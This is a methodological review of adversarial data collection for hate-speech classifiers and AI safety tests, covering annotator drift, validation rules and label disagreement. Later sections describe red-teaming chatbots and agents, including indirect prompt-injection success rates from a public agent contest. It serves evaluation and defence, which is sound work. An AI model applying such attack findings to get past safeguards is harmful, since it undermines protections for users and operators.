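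The grid lets us compare each model's score on the latest round in its training data with its score on the next round, which was new to it. M2 scored 90.2 on the test entries from round 1 and 66.1 on round 2, a gap of 24 points. The gap was 0.2 points for M3 (rounds 2 and 3) and about zero for M4 (rounds 3 and 4). Several other things also changed over the rounds, so the smaller gaps don't by themselves show that the later models had learned to recognise hate in general while M2 had only learned the tricks of round 1.

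The make-up of the rounds matters most. Round 1 consisted only of free inventions, while rounds 2, 3 and 4 were each half perturbations. M2 therefore faced a new kind of entry, while M3 and M4 faced new entries of the same kinds as in earlier rounds. The annotators also wrote the perturbations without feedback from the model, so half of each later round was less closely fitted to the current target's weaknesses. This would make a new round easier for its target and shrink the gap.

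The researchers also upsampled the new data by putting multiple copies of each entry into the training set. They used five copies for round 1, a hundred for round 2 and one for round 3, choosing whichever number worked best. As a result, adversarial entries from the latest round made up roughly 9% of M2's training data and 60% of M3's. Upsampling probably doesn't explain the pattern, though. When Vidgen and colleagues trained versions of the models without extra copies, the gaps were 22.6, 0.0 and 0.7 points, and the models trained on a single round show the same pattern.

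Round 1 therefore looks unlike the other rounds. The model trained only on round 1 scored 92.2 on that round's test but 47.7 on round 3, which is about chance. Even M2, which was trained on both round 1 and the existing datasets, did worse on round 3 than M1, which was trained on no adversarial entries. A team that stopped after one round of free writing and tested on a held-back part of it would have reported a rise from 45 to 90, but very little of that improvement carried over to what annotators wrote next.

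### HateCheck as an outside test

Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck as a test that stayed the same from round to round. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. They chose 29 of 59 candidate abilities that they could test with clear-cut examples. Eighteen tests cover forms of hate, such as threats or slurs, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble hate, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

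The designers generated most cases from templates, so that each of seven protected groups appears equally often. Five annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the designers dropped the case and all others from the same template, leaving 3,728 cases. Scoring each ability separately shows problems that a single F1 score would miss. Google Jigsaw's Perspective, a commercial moderation tool, correctly classified 98.6% of plain statements of hatred but only 3.8% of harmless negations, such as a sentence saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the suite to ten more languages.

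Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4, which recognised 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones. M2 recognised 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, where it did worse than M1. Round 1 had contained nearly twice as many hateful as harmless entries, which may have taught M2 to flag too much. The researchers aimed for an even split in later rounds.

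Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck was not fully independent of their training data. The weaknesses suggested in round 2 resemble the abilities that HateCheck tests. One was negativity about objects, with the example "this cup is totally rubbish", which is the cauliflower test reworded. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects. The concern is that annotators had practised the same kinds of trick, not that they copied cases. A search that ignored capitalisation and punctuation found only 21 entries that matched HateCheck cases. The rise to 95% is good evidence that training on the rounds repaired known weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody had listed.

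### New subject matter: emoji

*Hatemoji* tested one such weakness. Its three rounds are rounds 5 to 7 of the same series, and every entry had to contain at least one emoji. Ten annotators wrote about 2,000 entries in each of three consecutive weeks in 2021, and half of the entries were again perturbations. The first target was DeBERTa, a newer type of model, which had been trained on the four earlier rounds and the existing datasets.

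The fooling rate rose by 35 points to over 60%, higher than in round 1. After the researchers retrained the model on the first emoji entries, the rate fell by 24 points in round 6 and by only one more in round 7. F1 on the emoji test entries also changed most after the first retraining, when it rose from 49 to 77. It stayed at about 76 after the next two, while F1 on the older text entries barely changed.

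A low fooling rate did not carry over to a new kind of input, as also happened in the 2019 study when annotators began replying to conversations. For a safety test, this is a reason to change the subject when a series of rounds levels off. *Hatemoji* notes that annotators "can exhaust their creativity" and begin to write simplistic or unrealistic entries. Here, though, they were still fooling the model more than a third of the time in round 7, but training on their entries had stopped improving it.

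### How annotator drift distorts scores

Annotator drift is change over time in who writes the examples, how skilled they are, or how they interpret the guidelines. It makes scores hard to compare across rounds because each score depends on both the model and the people attacking it. The fooling rate was 28% in both rounds 3 and 4, for example. The model may not have changed, or it may have improved while its attackers improved equally.

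Vidgen and colleagues favour the second explanation. They report that annotators grew more skilled and wrote harder entries, so the falling fooling rate understates how much the models improved. This is plausible, but their grid gives it mixed support. M1 never changed, and nobody attacked it after round 1, so its scores on later rounds are a rough measure of difficulty. They rose from 54.4 in round 2 to 66.1 in round 3, then fell to 60.9 in round 4. By this measure, rounds 3 and 4 were easier than round 2, perhaps because entries inspired by real posts looked more like the posts in M1's training data. For the model trained only on round 2, round 3 was slightly easier than round 2, and round 4 was slightly harder.

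Ten annotators worked for 12 weeks, and another ten worked for the final four weeks. The project lasted a little over 16 weeks, so the second group may have largely replaced the first. If so, newcomers wrote much of round 4, so the round's difficulty is unlikely to come from annotators' growing skill.

Skill affects labels as well as writing. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to mark manipulation techniques, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. On the second pass they were faster and more confident, though they rated the task about a fifth more demanding. They kept only about 65% of their original labels. Some of the change was probably learning, since a language model given 30 labelled examples did slightly better with the later labels. Even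 so, the same person, using the same definitions, may label an item differently in round 4 than in round 1.

Some annotators in round 2 used templates, entering one sentence many times and changing only the group it named. In discussions, they said they wanted to cover many groups and to raise their own fooling rate by exploiting a weakness as often as possible. They were paid by the hour, so the score itself seems to have been enough motivation. Models learn such entries easily, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after round 2. HateCheck uses templates deliberately, to compare groups fairly, but its designers control how often each one appears.

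**Guidelines.** The researchers also updated their guidelines after every round, with the *Hatemoji* team doing so at daily meetings. Updates fix real problems, but they can leave identical texts with different labels in different rounds. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) recommends a set procedure for converting data from the old standard to the new one. Goldzycher and colleagues did this in their German hate-speech project by having an expert recheck the round 1 labels after a revision.

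A single new annotator can shift a small team's results. In the third round of *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator judged 66.7% of items to be stigmatising, while the two returning annotators judged 30.0% and 24.7% to be. The new annotator was not necessarily wrong, but anyone comparing rounds would have seen a rise in stigma that came from the change of staff.

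Annotators can tire during long projects. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 92 to 60 on a 100-point scale over seven batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they had stopped judging each tweet carefully. Working speed did not predict disagreement, so a rule against fast work would not have helped.

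Timing was the clearest predictor of agreement, which was 98 on tweets that all three annotators labelled within the same minute and 65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to a shared frame of mind and recommend that annotators work at the same time, in short periods. Near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were conferring, in which case the 98 is too high. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) also suggests that boredom and fatigue may make labels worse in the second half of a hate-speech labelling task. All of these studies concern people who label existing texts. Inventing texts that fool a model is probably more tiring, but there is little evidence on fatigue among adversarial writers.

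### When a model learns the writers

Even a stable team can distort a test if the same people wrote the training data. In round 2, Vidgen and colleagues found that scores were high when every annotator's work appeared in both the training and test sets, but dropped substantially when they held out some annotators' work from training. From then on, they took about half of each test set from annotators whose work the model had not trained on, using one to four such annotators per round.

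Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, had already found this effect in three non-adversarial datasets. In each, a small share of the workers had written most of the examples. A BERT model could often identify from the text alone which of the most productive workers had written an example. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by workers absent from the training data than on a random sample of the same size. The five groups of questions tested this way were small, so the individual figures are uncertain, but accuracy dropped on all five.

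A drop in accuracy on unseen workers' questions can also mean that those workers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved a few of a prolific worker's examples into the training set. In two of the datasets, accuracy on the rest of that worker's examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if they were only harder. The third dataset, with 380 workers and about 400,000 examples, showed little effect. Safety projects usually resemble the smaller datasets more, because the need to train and supervise workers limits the size of the team.

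The published scores from the hate-speech rounds allow a similar check. Each round had a development set, used for tuning, that contained no work by the held-out annotators. In round 3, M1 scored 66.1 on the test set and 58.2 on the development set. M1 had not trained on any annotator's entries, so the test entries must have been easier for such a model. The model trained only on round 3 scored 74.1 on the test set and 75.5 on the development set. Training on some of the annotators' entries apparently gave it an advantage of about nine points on their other work.

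The same calculation gives an advantage of about seven points in round 1 and eight in round 4, but only one in round 2. The round 2 test entries were harder for M1 as well, so much of the drop that first alarmed the researchers may have come from difficulty rather than familiarity. These estimates are crude, partly because the researchers used the development sets to decide when to stop training, but they suggest that using test entries written by familiar people can raise a model's score by several points.

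### Keeping the effect of annotators measurable

The most direct remedy is to reserve some annotators for the test set, as Nie and colleagues did. Nobody should train a model on these annotators' examples, including those from earlier rounds. This matters even if the evaluator trains no models, because a developer may have trained on published rounds by the same people. Reserving only one annotator is risky, since the score then depends on how difficult that person's examples are.

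Organisers can also attach an anonymous annotator ID to every entry, as Vidgen and colleagues did in their public dataset. Anyone can then recompute a score without the most productive writer or check whether newcomers and veterans get different results. A jump like the one in the stigma study is very hard to trace without these IDs.

Rotating annotators brings in new ideas and stops a model from learning a fixed group's habits. It works best when the organisers replace only part of the team at a time, so that they can compare how old and new members do against the same model in at least one round. A newcomer who also checks labels needs calibrating first. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes how this was done when one of three annotators left. The replacement practised on tweets that the others had already labelled, discussed disagreements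 with a researcher, and joined the regular work only after reaching the original team's level of agreement.

Annotation guidelines should not change during a round, and each label should be recorded with the version number of the guidelines used. If a rule has to change, the organisers can relabel the affected older items and report scores under both versions. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from the new guidelines.

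Repeated calibration items reveal drift in how people judge. The US national school assessment, NAEP, has used this method for years. According to NCES, the government agency that publishes its results, scorers also mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and the agency compares their marks with the original ones. Staff record every change to the scoring documents and review that record before the next assessment. A safety project could check for drift in the same way by mixing items from round 1 into the validators' work in every later round, without telling them which ones they are.

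A small set of repeated items can miss a change in how an annotator labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether sentences with a certain rhetorical pattern were annoying, and 80 items were repeated without warning. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches of recent sentences, but the repeats did not reveal the shift. A shift of that size would change only three or four labels out of 80, too few to distinguish from chance. Several hundred repeats would give a much better chance of detecting it.

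Calibration items test people's judgement but not their skill at fooling a model. To measure that skill, organisers could keep an old target model running and secretly send it a share of the attempts. Suppose annotators fool M2 on 34% of attempts in round 2. In round 3 they fool M3 on 28% of attempts and M2 on 40%. The annotators have become six points better at fooling M2, and M3 is 12 points harder to fool than M2 for the same people in the same round. Comparing only the 34% and 28% rates would have shown half of that 12-point improvement. The drawback is that entries that fool an outdated model are less useful as test items, but a tenth of a 5,000-entry round would be enough for a usable estimate.

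### Welfare and pay

People who write harmful inputs have to think like someone who wants to do harm, and they read a lot of harmful material. Pendse and Williams (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this can damage mental health in ways specific to adversarial work. They look for safeguards in professions with similar demands, including acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that success in this work depends on finding and reviewing ever more harmful content, and cites cases of post-traumatic stress disorder among content moderators. Most of this evidence comes from moderators, so the risk to adversarial annotators is more a reasonable inference than a measured rate.

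A decision about data quality can expose annotators to more hateful content. In rounds 3 and 4 of the hate-speech work, annotators visited hateful websites to make their entries more realistic, under supervision from the project leaders. More than half of the team had been targets of online abuse. Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on protecting annotators but do not report how the annotators fared. The *Hatemoji* team held briefings and regular check-ins and provided mental health support.

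Both projects paid annotators £16 an hour. In the first, this was about 50% above the local living wage of £10.85 and also covered training and meetings. With an hourly wage, annotators also don't lose money by taking a break or turning down a distressing topic, as they might if organisers paid for each successful attack.

Protecting annotators sometimes conflicts with measuring models well. Vidgen and colleagues kept their team small partly because they could not properly train and protect a larger one, but a model can more easily learn individual habits from a small team. Sharing the work among more people for shorter periods would reduce both each person's exposure to abuse and the influence of individual habits, though more people would need training. Organisers can also let annotators alternate between harmful and harmless entries and decline to write about a target group, especially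 one they belong to. They should record such refusals and any departures. If the people who know a form of abuse best are the first to stop writing about it, later rounds may test for it less well, and organisers could not tell why from the fooling rate alone.

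## Checking that a fooled model is really wrong

In an adversarial round, an input counts as a success when the target model's answer differs from the annotator's. The model may be wrong, but the annotator may also have chosen the wrong label, or the input may have no agreed answer. Kiela and colleagues therefore want examples that a model will misclassify "but that another person will not." Validators check whether other people classify the example correctly, and the rule they follow affects what the finished test measures.

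Apparent errors need checking because a small share of disputed inputs can account for most of them. Suppose 10% of the inputs in a round have arbitrary labels, because reasonable people would split evenly on them, and the model disagrees with the label on half of these. The model also errs on another 2% of all inputs, where the right answer is clear. Out of 1,000 inputs, annotators would find 70 apparent errors, of which 50 would be disputes about labels.

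Disputes would make up a smaller share of a weaker model's apparent errors. If the model made clear errors on 20% of all inputs, disputes would account for only 50 of its 250 apparent errors, or one in five. This share is likely to grow as models improve, because retraining can fix clear errors but can't teach a model to predict an arbitrary label.

In round 1 of Adversarial NLI, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, and validators confirmed that the model was wrong on 18.3% of all examples, so 62% of the apparent errors were real. Against the stronger models of rounds 2 and 3, the share of apparent errors that validators confirmed fell to about 49%. Most of that fall occurred in round 2, before the source texts changed in round 3.

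Paying writers a bonus for fooling the model can add to the problem, since mislabelling an input is an easy way to "fool" it. Nie and colleagues paid the bonus only after other people had confirmed the label, as did the 20-round inference study *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

### Validation rules compared

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, attribute unreliable labels to carelessness, unclear guidelines, and legitimate disagreement, such as whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. They argue that adversarial collection does little to address any of these, so validation is needed to make labels reliable.

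Projects have used quite different rules:

| Project | Who checks | When an example passes | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues, round 1 | One validator for every entry | The validator agrees | An expert corrects or excludes it |
| Vidgen and colleagues, rounds 2 to 4 | Three to five validators for an original entry that fooled the model, one for a perturbation | At most one validator objects (none for a perturbation) | An expert reviews it |
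| Nie and colleagues | Two validators for an example that fooled the model, and a third if they disagree | Two validators support the writer | It goes into training only if two validators agree on another label, and is discarded if there is no agreement |
| *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* | Three validators for every example, and two more if they disagree | All three agree, or four of five | It is discarded |
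| Goldzycher and colleagues, round 1 | One validator for every example | The validator agrees | An expert decides |

Expert review removes few examples. In round 1 of the hate-speech work, validators disputed 1,011 entries, and the experts excluded 385, about 3% of the total. The review keeps difficult cases in the test, but their labels then depend on the judgement of one or two people.

The 20-round study discarded far more. Of 11,000 examples written against an updated model, 6,911 (63%) passed, compared with 65% of those written against a fixed model and 70% of those written with no model. Writing against a model therefore added only five to seven percentage points to the loss, and most of the disagreement would have arisen anyway. These were training examples, so losing a third of them mainly wasted effort. In a test set, the same rule would also remove many of the subtle cases that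 a safety team most wants to measure.

The rules differ most on inputs without an agreed answer. The table below gives the chance that such an input passes with the writer's label, assuming two possible labels and validators who judge independently.

| Rule | People split evenly | 95% of people agree with the writer |
|---|---|---|
| One validator agrees | 50% | 95% |
| At least two of three agree | 50% | 99% |
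| At least four of five agree | 19% | 98% |
| All of the first three agree, or four of five | 22% | 98% |

A simple majority vote corrects careless mistakes, but it accepts as many evenly disputed inputs as a single validator does. In the earlier example, about 25 of the 45 errors confirmed by a two-of-three rule would be disputed inputs. With the rule from the 20-round study, about 11 of 31 would be disputed, and almost none of the clear errors would be lost.

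For rounds 2 to 4, Vidgen and colleagues describe checks on perturbations and on original entries that fooled the model, but none on original entries that the model got right. If an annotator mislabels a text and the model makes the same mistake, nobody notices, and the test counts the model's answer as correct. The Adversarial NLI test avoids this because it contains only confirmed model errors. If a safety test includes entries the model got right, validators should check at least a random sample of them.

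Validators may also be too ready to accept a label they can see. In the 20-round study, validators labelled each example without seeing the writer's label, while the hate-speech validators judged whether a given label was correct. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) suggests that official labels deserve no special trust. The task was to match names in a text to entries in a knowledge base, and people who checked the answers afterwards often confirmed the models' outputs at a higher rate than the reference labels. Organisers could show validators both the annotator's label and the model's, without saying which is which.

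Some doubtful labels remain whichever of these rules is used. An expert who examined 500 validated Adversarial NLI examples per round found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. In their last round, Goldzycher and colleagues gave nine annotators about 300 earlier examples each, chosen because the model misclassified them or had low confidence. The annotators disputed 132 labels, or roughly 5%.

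A correct label can also become wrong over time. One Adversarial NLI item states that *Toolbox Murders*, the title of films from 1978 and 2004, "is both 41 years old and 15 years old." Two validators confirmed this, but it was true only in 2019. Labels in safety tests can become outdated in the same way when slurs change meaning or a company revises its policy.

### Falling agreement in the hate-speech rounds

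Krippendorff's alpha measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give the same item different labels. Expected disagreement is how often they would do so if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

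Alpha depends on how common each label is. If half of all labels are "hateful", shuffled labels would differ 50% of the time, so raters who differ 10% of the time have an alpha of 0.8. If 90% of labels are the same, shuffled labels would differ only 18% of the time, and the same raters would have an alpha of 0.44.

In the hate-speech rounds, alpha was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. These figures cover only original entries and count a flag as a vote against the label. Validators used flags for unrealistic texts, among other things. Vidgen and colleagues do not say exactly which labels they compared. If they compared "hateful" with "harmless", pairs of raters differed about 9% of the time in round 2 and 24% in round 4. An alpha of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that half of the labels were wrong. Experts reviewed the entries that drew two or more objections.

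Vidgen and colleagues note that round 3 contained more subtle or implicit abuse, which people tend to disagree about. Their counts and error rates imply that such abuse rose from about 9% of the entries that fooled the model in round 2 to 23% in rounds 3 and 4. By a rough estimate, this increase explains at most half of the fall in alpha between rounds 2 and 3. Even if validators had agreed no better than chance on subtle abuse, and just as well as before on everything else, alpha would have fallen only to about 0.68.

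Other entries probably became harder to judge too. Round 3 introduced texts based on real posts, which are often less clear-cut than invented ones. The templates banned after round 2 were easy to label, so agreement in round 2 may have been unusually high.

Repeatedly revising the guidelines may also have led validators to understand them differently. Staff turnover is a less likely cause, because the second group of annotators probably arrived after most of the drop. Experts received 760 entries in round 2 and 981 in round 3. This increase is much smaller than would be expected from the change in alpha, although the counts include perturbations.

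The published figures don't show whether agreement fell because the entries were harder or because the shared understanding was looser. Repeating some round 2 items for calibration could have shown which, since harder new entries would not lower agreement on old ones.

Agreement between annotators doesn't have to fall as rounds continue. In the German hate-speech project, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was 0.83, 0.99 and 0.89 in the three rounds for which it was reported. But Goldzycher and colleagues had told annotators to avoid the grey areas of the definition, and the 0.99 covers only 138 new examples. In Adversarial NLI, a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, fell only from 0.72 to 0.68 over three rounds, but Nie and colleagues calculated it on the development and test sets after removing examples that failed validation. High agreement may therefore mean only that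 a project asked for clear cases or discarded the unclear ones.

### Using other models to find bad labels

Other models can help experts decide which labels to check first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. Manual review found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. Most of the other flagged questions were hard or depended on an image. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. In three examples it describes in detail, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, which suggests a faulty question.

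Wrong reference answers can be common in tests chosen for difficulty. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions, and leading models had failed most of them before the organisers accepted them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam, accepting 668 questions as released, repairing 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, eight models scored an average of 30 to 40 points higher after the corrections. Part of this gain may be circular, since the reviewers used models' answers as evidence when checking and repairing questions. Even so, a test with this many faulty items could make progress look slower than it is.

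In safety testing, agreement among models is weaker evidence of a bad label. Several models may miss the same veiled threat because they share a weakness, and a round should find items like this. Organisers can send an item to an expert when models agree against its label, but they shouldn't delete it for that reason.

### When people disagree about safety in good faith

Some disagreements remain even after every rater has read the guidelines carefully. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why, using DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation has safety ratings from 123 people and a label from experts. For each person, the researchers fitted simple rules to predict when that person calls a reply unsafe, then compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels.

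They found three sources of disagreement, which call for different responses:

- **Misunderstanding the task.** Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. Better instructions and training can fix this.
- **An unclear policy.** Raters differed on whether a chatbot may change the subject or ask a follow-up question when a user says something harmful. The policy needs to answer this.
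- **Different values.** College-educated raters judged one reply, which could be read as medical advice to drink tea for a cough, to be unsafe, while those with less education judged it safe. More training would not settle this, and someone has to decide whose view counts.

The rules only approximate how people judge, and the researchers don't claim that education or age causes these differences. They also note that unclear policy and differing values overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Replacing people with language models would not remove the disagreement. When five models labelled another safety dataset, each pair gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items.

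This is a problem for rounds with three to five validators, because the result can depend on who they are. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels of five people rating AI-generated images. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that panels of other raters considered safe. Balancing panels by demographic group is only a rough remedy. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and individual rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographic groups do, though values and habits are expensive to measure.

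Harm ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of AI-generated images, all five ethnic groups gave higher harm scores when asked about harm to others than about harm to themselves. The gap ranged from 0.14 points among Black raters to 0.39 among Latinx raters. Validators should therefore know whether they are judging harm to themselves or to others.

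Organisers have three main ways to handle disputed items.

One option is to drop items on which annotators disagree. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and acceptable responses, reports that items that confused its classifier also tended to divide human annotators. When it used confusing items as examples for creating new data, it chose only those on which all annotators agreed, so that the new data would be harder for the classifier but not for people. The drawback is that a test built this way may omit whole areas of contested speech, so a model could score well and still handle those areas badly.

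Keeping only examples that annotators agree on may also distort training. Li and Michael (2022) point out in a workshop paper, *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, that searching for examples where an annotator disagrees with the model may collect too many ambiguous inputs, while filtering for agreement among annotators may leave too few. In their experiments, a natural language inference model trained only on adversarial data was overconfident, especially on ambiguous inputs. Mixing in ordinary data reduced the problem. They did not examine whether a test set built the same way gives misleading scores.

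**Organisers can keep the spread of answers instead of reducing it to a single label.** For example, they can record that 40% of raters considered a reply unsafe and compare the model with that figure. This preserves minority views, but it takes many raters. If 40% of the relevant population would call a reply unsafe, most of a random panel of five would still call it unsafe about 32% of the time. With 20 raters, the standard error of the estimated share is 11 percentage points, and with 123 it is about 4. Few adversarial projects could pay for that many raters on every item, but they could do so for a few hundred disputed ones.

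Validators can judge whether a text breaks a written policy, whatever they personally think of it. Goldzycher and colleagues added rules to theirs as disputes arose. For example, a migrant group counted as protected only if it had a history of marginalisation in German-speaking countries. They also asked annotators who quoted hate speech to hint at whether the author agreed with it. Such rules make labels easier to check, but the score then measures compliance with one organisation's policy.

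Even with a written policy, annotators' labels need checking. In round 3 of the German project, annotators checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged and labelled 87 of them hateful. An expert rejected 40 of these labels. All 40 came from one annotator, who had mostly labelled sentences hateful when they attacked unprotected groups or when the article was only reporting hate.

A written policy seems the best basis for the main score in a pass-or-fail safety test, because developers can see what the test requires. Organisers should settle the policy before the round and tell annotators that exploiting its gaps doesn't count as fooling the model. Items on which trained validators still disagree can go into a separate set, with every vote recorded, and be left out of the model error rate. Zhai and colleagues did something similar with their 689 uncertain questions, publishing each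 with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. In a safety project, a growing number of such items on one topic would show where the policy needs work before the next round.

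## Running rounds against chat models and agents

A classifier answers with one of a few labels, so organisers can spot a failure by comparing its label with the annotator's. A chat model writes a reply of any length. An agent, which is a model that can use tools such as email or a database, also takes actions. Rounds against these targets differ from classifier rounds in four ways:

- Somebody has to grade each reply or action against a policy before it counts as a failure.
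- The same input can get a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random.
- An attacker can work towards a failure over many messages.
- Many targets run on the developer's servers, and the developer can change them during a round.

### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

Facebook researchers extended the 2019 classifier loop to chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers chatted with a bot and tried to draw offensive replies from it. Conversations ran to 14 messages, with the crowdworker going first. After each reply, the crowdworker estimated how much of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or over half. Three other people later checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. A conference version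 of the paper appeared in 2021 as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*.

About 24% of the bots' replies were offensive, but 79% of the conversations contained at least one offensive reply. A chat model's fooling rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the organisers say whether they counted replies or conversations.

The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation. Xu and colleagues think this happened because crowdworkers were learning the particular bot's weaknesses. Part of the rise may have come from the crowdworkers' own messages, which became more offensive as conversations went on, since the bots tended to answer offensive messages with offensive replies.

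The rates of offensive replies during collection were a poor way to compare bots. A version that avoided gendered words replied offensively 40.1% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the ordinary bot, yet the two did about equally well on a fixed test. Xu and colleagues warn against such comparisons because the crowdworkers' skill and experience varied during collection.

They set aside 180 conversations for the fixed test, 30 from each of six bots. Each model under test replied to the same partial conversations, and three people judged each reply. The ordinary bot's replies were acceptable 55% of the time. Adding a filter trained on earlier data, including the 2019 messages, raised this to 87.2%, and a filter also trained on the new conversations raised it to 94.4%. Taking conversations from six bots limits the bias against any one of them. But the newest filter was trained on conversations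 collected in the same way, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with that kind of conversation.

The attacker in a stored conversation also can't react to the model being tested. Crowdworkers attacked ten bots of different strength, but not the one with the newest filter, so the 94.4% comes only from stored conversations.

### Who writes, who checks and who updates the target

Recent projects are much larger, but most leave out part of the loop. The table compares Bot-Adversarial Dialogue with the public contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the university tournament in *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese-language test *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and MLCommons' AILuminate.

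| Project | Who writes | Who checks | What is public | Is the target updated between rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Three other people | Conversations and models | No, though annotators attacked several versions |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Nearly 2,000 contest participants | AI judges, with human experts for appeals | Results and sample scenarios, with a release of test cases planned | No |
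| Goyal and colleagues | Attack bots built by five teams | A code analyser, then three human experts | Results, with a release of the conversations promised | Yes, by five defence teams |
| Li and colleagues | A language model, starting from collected prompts | An AI judge, then human auditors | Scores and evaluation code, but not the questions | Only when developers happen to release new models |
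| *AILuminate* | Contracted suppliers | AI evaluators, with human spot checks | Practice prompts, but not the official ones | Only when developers happen to release new models |

Only the university tournament built updates to the target into its schedule, and there the attackers were bots.

### The agent red-teaming contest

The security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran their contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, the model acted as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Each scenario had a policy and a definition of success. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. The organizers released new scenarios in four weekly waves.

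Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a higher average attack success rate, 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, not attempts. That rate was 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent and 27.1% for attacks placed in outside material that the agent read. A test that covers only the chat window would miss most attacks of the second kind.

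OpenAI's o3 was added late, and the organisers note that this may have inflated its attack success rate. Participants had practised for weeks by then, so this is annotator drift within a single month.

AI judges made the first decision on each attempt, and human experts from the UK and US government institutes handled appeals. Appeals would mostly correct successes that a judge had wrongly denied, because participants had no reason to appeal ones it had wrongly granted. The organisers filtered the successes again with a stricter AI judge before building a test from the results.

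They then built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark by sampling up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, this produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840. Nearly every combination reached the limit of five, so easily fooled models do not dominate the test.

The organisers ran ART on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models came close to 100%. The second figure is less informative than it seems, because if each attack had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. Attacks on the same scenario are not independent, but any attack success rate still needs to be reported with the number of attempts.

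Most of the 19 models had also been contest targets, so ART contains attacks chosen because they had worked on those same models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were not in the contest, so their results are more informative. Both also failed in nearly all scenarios within 100 attacks, which means many of the attacks exploit weaknesses that models share.

Further tests of transfer between models support this. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Some attacks were near-copies of one another, and one reusable attack worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so there were fewer separate ideas than successful attacks.

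The organisers changed the scenarios from week to week but did not retrain the models, so the contest was not a full loop. They planned to release test cases but keep a private leaderboard and refresh it with attacks from later contests. The leaderboard would resist overfitting only if those attacks stayed private while it used them.

### Amazon's Adversarial Arena

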